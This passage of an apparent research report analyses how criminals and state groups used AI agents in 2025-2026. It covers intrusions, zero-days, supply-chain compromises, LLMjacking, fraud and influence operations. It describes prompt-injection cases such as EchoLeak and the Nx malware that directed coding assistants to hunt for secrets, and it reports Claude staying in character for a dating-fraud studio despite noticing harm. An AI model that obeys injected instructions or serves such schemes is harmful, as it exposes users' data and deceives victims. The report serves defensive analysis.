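Gambit's next major case further supported the view that agents mainly save time. Cursor, which SpaceX finished buying in August 2026, is a coding assistant with an agent that can run commands. Later that month, Satter (2026) reported in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* that hackers had used Cursor to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms.

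The evidence came from an exposed server associated with a ransomware group called Aur0ra. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) counts 28 chat sessions between April 8 and May 21, covering ten targets. Reuters independently identified six of the victims, so this case depends less on Gambit's account than the Mexican one does. The victims included a German maker of garage doors and a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing decks. Cheaper attacks should make such obscure targets worthwhile, although ransomware gangs were already attacking companies like them before agents existed.

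The agent scanned networks, checked what stolen accounts were allowed to do and tried to gain further access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* quotes Gambit's finding that most of the agent's commands failed on the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions and others never did. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, still estimated that AI had probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster".

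Sela's figure is an expert's impression, since nobody timed the same hackers without the agent. If it is right, a ten-day job would take about seven or eight days. In the invented example from the first section, a saving of that size would lower the threshold from $50,000 to between $33,000 and $38,000. Some new victims would become worth attacking, but far fewer than if an agent did the whole job for $10.

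The case left the argument about skill unsettled because observers interpreted the same logs in opposite ways. eSecurity Planet described experienced criminals cutting out slow manual steps. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compared the operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. The failed commands fit either description, since an expert or a beginner would have had to keep correcting the agent.

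### How much skill still matters

Larger samples give a better idea of how typical these cases are. The largest is Anthropic's set of 832 banned accounts from the year to March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's catalog of attack techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the person behind the account seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the components are added instead of multiplied, an account can rank as risky even if it had no known victim or no clear malicious intent. The score measures how worrying the misuse was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

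The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both periods, but requests shifted from malware and phishing messages towards work inside a network, such as finding out which user accounts exist there. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise.

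Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, by which they mean using software around the model to link the stages of an attack so that the agent can go from one to the next without a person.

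The data support the finding about skill better than the claim about orchestration. MITRE's catalog had no entry for orchestration, so the study could not count it across accounts, and the main example is a single case, GTG-1002. Using the model to move through a network after a break-in was the best statistical marker of risk. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

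People who used only the chatbot also scored about the same as people who used Claude Code. Claude Code makes orchestration much easier, although using it is not orchestration in itself, so one would expect at least a small gap if orchestration already set attackers apart. Elsewhere the study predicts that orchestration "will become" the difference between attackers, and its evidence fits that prediction better than the claim that it already is.

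Cisco Talos reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that Talos studied records hackers had accidentally exposed online. One person who understood little programming got a model to write software for knocking websites offline, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. But they could not fix or improve the software alone, and the model had begun to refuse. A more capable French-speaking operator used AI to build a system that automatically stole passwords and other secrets. Its target list had 9,180 entries, and Talos found data from 54 of them, or about one in 170.

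The Hephaestus toolkit was at the upper end and divided the work among more than a dozen specialized agents. Talos reports that the toolkit's operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into organizations mainly in Southeast Asia. Hephaestus could go from researching a victim to securing lasting access with no human action. This is evidence that the early stages of an attack can run unattended, but Talos does not describe the toolkit stealing data or demanding money without people.

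The two studies are compatible because Talos looked at what attackers managed to do, while Anthropic's score depends partly on how much the model contributed. A beginner who relies on Claude for everything can therefore score highly without breaking into anything. Together, the studies suggest that beginners now attempt work that only experts used to do, but experts still get much better results.

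Talos did not publish the number of attackers it studied, and it chose its examples to show a range of behavior. It also had difficulty telling who was an attacker, because some people in the logs may have been testing systems with the owner's permission or looking for flaws to report for a reward. One person in the logs had an agent try around 1.9 million passwords against a website, without success, in sessions that showed signs of both legitimate consulting and unauthorized attacks.

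### Small groups with large campaigns

Anthropic went further in September 2026, saying that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It based this claim on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it describes as its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

The best example is GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The attacks ran for a month on stolen access to AI models, so other customers paid for the usage and the activist's traffic was mixed in with theirs.

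Other cases involved people with more experience. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, a clear case of leverage. The same affiliate also collected login credentials for systems at more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another of the group's break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one method with small changes.

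ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and GTG-50020 had broken into hotel booking and financial platforms. Even the activist built specialized tools, and it is unclear how much they already knew. The cases are therefore better evidence for another statement in the same report, that AI has closed a gap in labor and tools. One person or a few people can run a campaign that once needed a team, but most who did so in 2026 seem to have been skilled already.

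### Finding new flaws

Tests in 2024 had suggested that agents were of little use for finding zero-days. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several prominent criminals had planned together to use it in a mass attack on users of a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google alerted the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

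Google had high confidence that a model, though probably not its own Gemini, had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score, which is good evidence that a model wrote it. The evidence that a model found the flaw is less direct. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and conventional scanners tend to miss. But a human expert could also have noticed it and then asked a model to write the code. Criminals are documented as having the finished exploit, but Google did not report any victims.

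The activist's campaign provides firmer evidence of use against real organizations. According to Anthropic, the activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that set agents to look for flaws around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The agents examined the software of network devices, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on the group's own copies. One of these workflows yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Separate work on a major security product uncovered several new flaws that the group confirmed in its lab. The group targeted roughly fifty organizations, including government agencies around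 the world, but all its hands-on intrusions were against victims in China.

### Malware that consults a model

AI-written malware usually runs like any other program once finished. A few malicious programs contact a language model while running. One is PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that requests new code from Gemini to modify itself and avoid security software that recognizes the old version.

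PROMPTSPY, Android spyware discovered by the security company ESET, is closer to an agent. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with the taps and swipes to perform. According to early reports, PROMPTSPY used this to keep itself running on the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group infers from the design that its makers intended it for other tasks too, because the main instructions don't fix the goal. Google reported no victims and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. It also disabled the resources behind the program. Attackers whose malware depends on a commercial model risk having the provider cut it off.

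Google observed a simpler use of AI in attacks on Ukrainian organizations. Two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contained AI-written filler code meant to disguise their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places for no practical reason.

A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 had meanwhile found a more practical way to keep changing its malware. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The finished malware did not need to consult a model once it was on the victim's computer. The group used it in a campaign against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its human operators stepped in mainly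 to refine the agents' instructions.

Anthropic argues that such attackers can, "at least in theory", change their malware faster than defenders can learn to recognize it. But defenders can also detect intruders by looking for unusual behavior, such as an account suddenly exporting a whole mailbox, and changing the malware does not hide that.

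## 2025 and 2026: attackers turn an organization's own agents against it

By 2026 many of the organizations under attack were running agents too. An intruder who brings an agent still has to find a way in, steal passwords and work out what each password opens. The victim's own agent doesn't need to do any of this, because the organization has already given it an account and connected it to the systems it needs. Its activity also looks normal in the logs.

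An organization's agent often holds permissions across email, source code and cloud accounts, and it reads text written by outsiders, such as customers' emails, bug reports and web pages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's list of three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system: the system reads text from untrusted sources, has access to sensitive data, and can send information out. An agent that answers complaints usually meets all three, since it has to read the complaint, look up the customer's account and send a reply.

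Attackers can also misuse an agent without deceiving it. They can steal its credentials, tamper with the software around it or run their own work on the account that pays for it. Most documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve these methods, and deception of the model appears mainly in researchers' tests.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler could write to the folder that held the billing records. Customers could not, but they could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. When one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records, without the customer having to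 break into anything.

One remedy is to make each request carry its own permission, so that the compiler can write only where the customer could have written. This is harder with an agent, because the agent may not be able to tell who is making the request. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and any documents the software has fetched as one sequence of text, and it uses all of it to work out what to write next. Developers can label the parts, and training makes a model more likely to obey its developer than a web page, but the software does not enforce this learned tendency.

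The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending their own command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Models have no such separate channel for data. They also respond unpredictably, so a defense that stops an attack ten times may fail the next time. Brodt and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has warned that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading and that people dangerously misunderstand the problem.

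Newer models resist these attacks better but are not immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor and designed the attacks itself, so the results show that the models can still be deceived but give little indication of how often criminals succeed.

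An attacker carries out a direct prompt injection by typing malicious instructions into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in an email, document or web page that someone else's agent reads. Indirect injection offers more scale because a single web page can affect every user whose agent opens it, with no extra work for the attacker.

### One theft and 700 organizations

In the largest theft of this period that involved a company's agent, the agent was Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. The attack did not use prompt injection. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and could connect it to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. Each connection relied on an access token, a digital key that lets one program act inside another without a password.

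In August 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 stole these tokens and used them to enter the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group dated the activity from at least August 8 to August 18 and found that the group systematically exported large volumes of data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

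The thieves stole the tokens without deceiving the Drift agent, and its language model played no part. A simple contact form with the same connections would have exposed the same data. The case is relevant because agents need such connections to be useful, so companies that adopt more agents issue more tokens and leave more of them with outside suppliers.

Tokens stolen from one supplier can give attackers access to many organizations. UNC6395 may have reached more than 700 organizations in 11 days, or about 64 a day, after one theft. The attackers who broke into firewalls in early 2026 got into about 15 a day and needed a working password for each. The comparison is rough because the 700 organizations were "potentially affected" and did not all necessarily lose data.

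This kind of reach also changes which victims are worth attacking. In the invented example from the first section, a company had to be worth more than $500 to the attacker even when an agent did the work for $10. If each Drift customer's data were worth only $200, nobody would attack those customers one at a time. But the data of 700 customers would be worth $140,000, which could justify months of work on the one supplier that connects them.

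The stolen records could also lead to further break-ins. Paganini's *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (2025) reported that the group was collecting other credentials from the data, including keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data storage company Snowflake. Customers sometimes paste such keys into support requests, which end up in Salesforce. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that the group had also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections. Google advised customers to treat every token they had given Drift as compromised.

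### Coding assistants that search for the attacker

Coding assistants are attractive targets because they run commands on a developer's computer, which often holds passwords for the company's code and cloud accounts. In two cases from the summer of 2025, attackers aimed instructions at the assistants.

In July 2025, an outsider got malicious instructions into an official release of the add-on for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The add-on had close to a million installations, so this one change could have done enormous damage, although that potential damage is not documented. Amazon withdrew the release and said that an error in the added code had kept it from running and that no customer resources were affected. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they had wanted to expose Amazon's poor security.

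A month later, an attack on Nx, a popular free tool for building software, did succeed. Attackers published tampered versions of Nx that stole passwords and keys from developers who installed them. The malicious program also checked whether the computer had an AI coding assistant, such as Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool or Amazon Q, and if so, told the assistant to look for valuable files. Some assistants refused, and others did the search. The program then posted what it had found in a public collection of files under the victim's own account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The security company GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 distinct secrets in over 1,000 of these collections.

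Data-stealing malware has long searched computers without AI, usually by looking for particular file names or text patterns. The Enron test by Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can find many passwords these searches miss, but a model costs far more to run. In the Nx attack, the victims' own AI subscriptions covered that cost.

The method also creates ambiguity, because the record of such a search shows a developer's usual assistant reading the developer's own files, as it does every day. An investigator would have to find out that the request came from a tampered package rather than the developer.

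A criminal group known as TeamPCP has since made similar methods part of large campaigns. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarizes Google's findings from that September. The group stole credentials by compromising software on three of the main sites where developers download packages. In some cases its malware planted files that led the victim's coding assistant to run the group's programs. The malware also contained text meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part.

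These cases fit Google's broader warning that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools has significantly increased the risks of relying on other people's software. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) also covered this warning. Neither account gives the number of victims whose assistants ran TeamPCP's programs, so there is no good measure of how much this documented technique added to ordinary malware.

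### Malicious add-ons and a compromised connector

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, with access to their files and programs. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, many of them from a public marketplace. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, reported finding malicious and insecure skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed people distributing packages that were disguised as OpenClaw skills and contained hidden routines for running unauthorized code.

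A malicious skill works much like a fake phone app. The user installs it voluntarily, and it inherits the access the user has given the agent. If the skill's own code can steal files, it does not need to manipulate the model. A legitimate skill can also cause harm if it handles passwords carelessly, because a malicious skill or a prompt injection might then expose them.

Google considered this method opportunistic because the attacker has to wait for someone to install the skill and can't easily choose the victim. Its report documents the distribution of malicious skills but names no organization that suffered a loss. OpenClaw's marketplace has since begun scanning every skill published there.

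The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 had clearer consequences. LiteLLM is free software that companies use to connect their programs to models from several providers, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising it and several other tools, including Trivy, which developers use to check their software for flaws. The group used its access to plant a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the systems where victims built their software. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled many related cases.

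TeamPCP made money by working with ransomware and extortion groups. Specializing like this is one way around Herley's bottleneck of turning access into money, because a group that is good at compromising software can leave the negotiations to others.

TeamPCP tampered with a package and stole keys, a conventional theft that did not require manipulating a model. In May 2026, Google warned that attackers with this kind of access might later use a company's internal AI systems to find sensitive information and explore its network. The Nx attackers had already done something similar on individual developers' computers.

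### Someone else's AI bill

Attackers may also want an organization's AI account for the computing power it can buy. Using someone else's account this way is usually called LLMjacking, after "cryptojacking", the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

Google described one such intrusion in its September 2026 report. The attacker entered a company's cloud through an access token that had leaked from GitHub, switched on AI services and requested more graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* dates the intrusion to April and adds that the attacker installed software for running agents. The attacker used the company's account to run new agents and did not rely on any the company may already have had.

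Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) drew on a series of break-ins Mandiant had investigated. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. In one case the attackers sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Several victims had never turned on the AI services they were billed for, so avoiding AI did not protect them.

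Some attackers used the access themselves, and others sold it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim company was charged almost $1 million. The service would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to match that charge, so it probably earned far less than it cost the victim, but this hardly matters to the seller because the seller does not pay for the models.

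Reselling AI access is also easier than extortion, because the seller does not have to judge what the victim's data is worth, negotiate a ransom or move money out of a bank. According to Mitchell, the average underground price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand grew faster than supply. Password-stealing malware has begun to search for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain access keys in plain text.

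The buyers can then attack other organizations more cheaply and under someone else's name. The activist GTG-50029 used stolen access to models this way. A provider that traces such an attack will first find the company whose key the attacker used, and that company may not know about the attack.

Stolen keys are at the serious end of a range of misuse. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes the mild end, where people persuade a company's customer service chatbot to write code for them. This is direct prompt injection in real use, but the company loses little.

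Attempts are much more common than known losses. Techzine reported that researchers' decoys, which imitated AI services left open to the internet, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. The sessions show that people were searching systematically for such services, but a decoy has no customers or data to lose, and one attacker can account for thousands of sessions.

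### Flaws that researchers found first

Researchers have found many ways to deceive the agents that organizations use, usually before any known attack. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

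EchoLeak is a clear example of a confused deputy. The outsider had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did, and the email could get Copilot to use that access for the outsider. The attack was also easy to attempt, since anyone can send an email.

Other companies' products had similar weaknesses. Brodt and colleagues list two examples, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack. ForcedLeak exposed customer records in Salesforce's Agentforce and required only a $5 purchase. GeminiJack let an attacker extract corporate data from Google's Gemini Enterprise just by sharing a document or calendar invitation. In January 2026 researchers showed that an uploaded document could cause Notion AI to leak personnel data.

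Agents that operate a web browser are especially exposed because the user is logged in to email and other accounts while the agent reads pages that anyone could have written. In August 2025, researchers testing Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, found that text on a GitHub page could lead the agent to leak the user's Gmail messages and send fraudulent ones. The problem persisted in newer products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. One attack worked by corrupting an agent's memory. Constantin traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

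These cases are demonstrations, but attackers may have used the same methods unnoticed, since a successful attack on an assistant such as Copilot might look in the logs like an employee asking a question and getting an answer. The statement that no customers were affected usually comes from the vendor, which has the best view of the logs but also an interest in reassuring people.

Still, criminals have a good reason to prefer other methods. A stolen token works every time until someone cancels it, whereas injected text may fail whenever the model, the wording or the user's question changes. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers had not broken through the core protections of leading models and were relying on traditional methods, such as tampered software, to reach the systems around those models. But interest in prompt injection was growing. That August, *Cybercriminals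 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it.

### How well "promptware" describes the real attacks

Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name, because injected text can do what malware does, including spying on users, stealing data and running programs. They call such text "promptware" and divide a promptware attack into seven stages, adapting the sequence security specialists use for ordinary intrusions.

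1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's training or instructions to refuse, which is commonly called jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reports or works out which files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives in the agent's memory, or in a document it will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
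6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, spends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Reconnaissance comes third, rather than first as in an ordinary intrusion, because the attacker may not know in advance which agent will read the text. Attackers can skip or combine stages, and the paper presents the sequence as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification.

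The paper applies this scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 and finds that attacks have become more elaborate. Those from 2023 involved two or three stages, while several from 2025 and early 2026 involved five. The abstract reports at least 21 cases with four or more stages, but the introduction reports at least 15. The paper's table supports the higher number. EchoLeak involved four stages: the email had to reach the model, get around its restrictions, remain in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and extract data.

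This trend reflects changes in products and research more than changes in criminal activity. Nearly all of the cases are demonstrations. They gained stages partly because agents gained memory and tools, which an attack needs to persist or spread. Reconnaissance appears in only one of the 36 cases, and command and control in two. In November 2024, an agent called Freysa transferred $47,000 to the winner of a public contest in which people paid for the chance to talk it into releasing its prize money. The paper presents this as the first real financial loss, but it was not a theft.

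The table leaves out Amazon Q and Nx, and OpenClaw and LiteLLM came too late to be included. The scheme fits the real cases poorly.

| Case | How the attackers got in | Whether text directed a victim's model |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Tampered official release | Intended, but the added code did not run |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | No |
| Nx, August 2025 | Tampered package | Yes, once ordinary malware was running |
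| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Fake add-ons | Not necessary, because hidden code could do the harm |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tampered package | No |
| TeamPCP's malware, reported September 2026 | Tampered packages | Yes, in some cases |
| Hijacked cloud accounts, 2026 | Stolen keys and tokens | No |

Among the completed attacks of 2025, Nx comes closest to the one described in the paper, but the order of its stages was reversed. In the paper's worst outcome, injected text gets an agent to run the attacker's program, and a conventional attack can then begin. The Nx attackers already had a program running on the victim's computer and used it to instruct the agent. A defense that checks incoming emails and web pages for suspicious text would have missed these instructions because they came from inside the computer.

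TeamPCP's planted files fit better. They stayed in the victim's project until a coding assistant read them, which matches the paper's description of persistence, and they led the assistant to act for the group. But here too, the group first got in through tampered software.

The scheme is more useful for finding places to stop an attack than for describing what attackers have done so far. For example, it shows that an organization can limit the damage from a successful injection by giving the agent fewer permissions. It also separates attacks on the model from thefts that merely involve an AI product, such as the Salesloft Drift breach, which would not count as promptware. Headlines about "AI agent breaches" often obscure this distinction.

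Google Cloud forecast that targeted attacks on companies' AI systems would rise significantly in 2026, and it tied the rise to prompt injection. Attacks on those systems did become more prominent, but the best-documented losses came from stolen keys and tampered software.

One of the clearest real cases of prompt injection came from an established company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported in December 2026 that Alibaba's cloud business had been sending AI agents text asking for user-side data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse of its services and said it would stop. An administrator who found such a request in an agent's log could reasonably have suspected a criminal.

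## 2025 and 2026: agents behind fake people, fraud and floods of messages

Organizations deliberately keep some channels open to strangers. Companies read job applications and pay invoices, regulators accept public comments, and software projects invite reports of flaws. Attackers can use these channels without breaking in. The effort of writing something plausible used to limit abuse, but language models now make that easy.

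In most documented cases of this kind of abuse, a model only wrote the text and a person or an ordinary script sent it, although news reports often attribute the abuse to "AI agents".

### Remote workers under false names

For years, North Korea has earned money despite international sanctions by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In the same August report that described the extortionist GTG-2002, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such workers were using Claude to invent career histories, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea used to train these workers for years, which limited how many jobs it could fill, and Anthropic argued that AI removes this limit.

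The model wrote text and code, and a person passed them on to the employer. This is the lowest degree of AI involvement, but it can cover most of a programmer's job. As in the break-in cases, the workers' requests to the model are only indirect evidence of their skill.

Fraudulent employment avoids Herley's problem of turning access into money because the employer pays a salary. The employer also gives the worker an account on its systems, which provides leverage if the worker decides to steal data. The scheme is harder to scale because someone still has to attend meetings.

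### The Railway phishing campaign

In early 2026 the security company Huntress discovered a phishing campaign that used Railway, a commercial hosting service. CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations* reported that a fairly small group, using about a dozen internet addresses, had broken into the Microsoft cloud accounts of hundreds of businesses. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* counted 344 victim organizations in one wave. Huntress thought it had probably found only a fraction of the victims.

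The attackers abused a Microsoft sign-in method for devices on which typing a password is awkward, such as televisions. The user confirms the sign-in on a second device. Victims unknowingly approved the attacker's access on Microsoft's real login page, so there was no fake page to notice.

EvilTokens is a criminal service that sells this kind of phishing. Its AI features tailored the messages, and Huntress found no two alike across the 344 organizations, which makes them harder to filter. Jamie Levy of Huntress said on a Microsoft podcast (2026) that the attackers could go from a captured token to a drafted wire-fraud email within minutes, without manual work. The email would come from a colleague's real account, which makes a false payment request more convincing.

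These descriptions suggest that a model wrote text inside an automated sequence, rather than an agent deciding what to do next. This automation was enough to increase scale. Microsoft observed a higher success rate than in earlier attacks of this type and credited the automation. In Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), Huntress chief executive Kyle Hanslovan said buyers of such a service no longer needed engineering skills.

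Huntress also reports that phishing with this sign-in method rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The figure covers all such phishing, so it does not show how much of the rise came from AI.

Agents did more of the work in a similar campaign by GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware automatically. According to Anthropic, the group's AI workflows set up the phishing sites, sent the emails and monitored for victims who responded. The group stole email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office.

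### Dating apps with 4,700 AI personas

Some fraud also depends on long conversations, which used to require one person for every few victims. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Users who ran out of messages had to buy more. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most 94 per person.

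The studio also used real people, about one for every three personas. They made the live video calls that Claude could not make, and to send a text reply they only had to tap one suggested by another model.

Nobody directed the personas' conversations in this fraud, but the personas were barely agents. They followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages, and conventional software handled the matching and payments.

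The fraud was hard to recognize from any single conversation. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the conversations did not reveal that users were paying because they believed they had met a real person. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but Claude still replied in character. The studio also deceived Apple and Google by designing the apps to look different during app store review.

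### False personas for political clients

In its first threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 false personas on social media for paying clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. Software carried out these decisions, so the system was closer to an agent than a text generator. The operator still chose the clients and the political message.

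The nine influence operations in the September 2026 report varied more. In Kenya, someone gave Claude talking points and received batches of 50 posts meant to look spontaneous. In Bangladesh, a script requested fixed batches of false headlines and stories for videos. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. In all three cases, the model supplied text, and people or conventional software handled the other steps.

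An operation linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK made fuller use of an agent. Several people shared one agent, which kept long-term notes on banned words and approved sources. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live political conversations. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realize AI was involved. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, although a committee reviewed material.

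Another operation targeted a formal channel, the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator had Claude write testimony about the war in Sudan for two named people to deliver as independent witnesses. Anthropic says in its overview that someone delivered ghostwritten testimony in a live session, but in its detailed account it says it cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its audience.

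### OpenAI's Russian and Iranian cases

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The Russian one ran a supposed think tank in Latin America under an invented leader named Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees apparently did the think tank's research in good faith, without knowing who was behind it. ChatGPT wrote fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

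One fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May featured a supposed water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government had to deny it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact at five out of six and the Iranian campaign's at four. Most operations OpenAI had previously tracked scored one or two.

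The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. ChatGPT polished the articles and wrote the pitches. Roughly a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, which often drew little reaction. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that does not show how many people read the articles. ChatGPT also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

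In both campaigns, the model wrote text and people ran the operation. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Their use of ChatGPT even made it clearer who was responsible. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operators used it to write updates for their bosses. Because these updates discussed wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the think tank.

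Anthropic also uses a six-point scale to rate how far content spreads beyond where it first appears. The ratings suggest that more autonomous AI did not lead to a larger audience.

| Operation | What the AI did | Rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Wrote posts from supplied talking points | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | 2 |
| MEK-linked operation | Impersonated an activist in live conversations | 2 |
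| Bangladeshi false news | Wrote stories when a script requested them | 3 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Edited articles, wrote pitches and comments | 4 |
| Russian think tank in Latin America | Wrote fake documents, audio scripts and internal reports | 5 |

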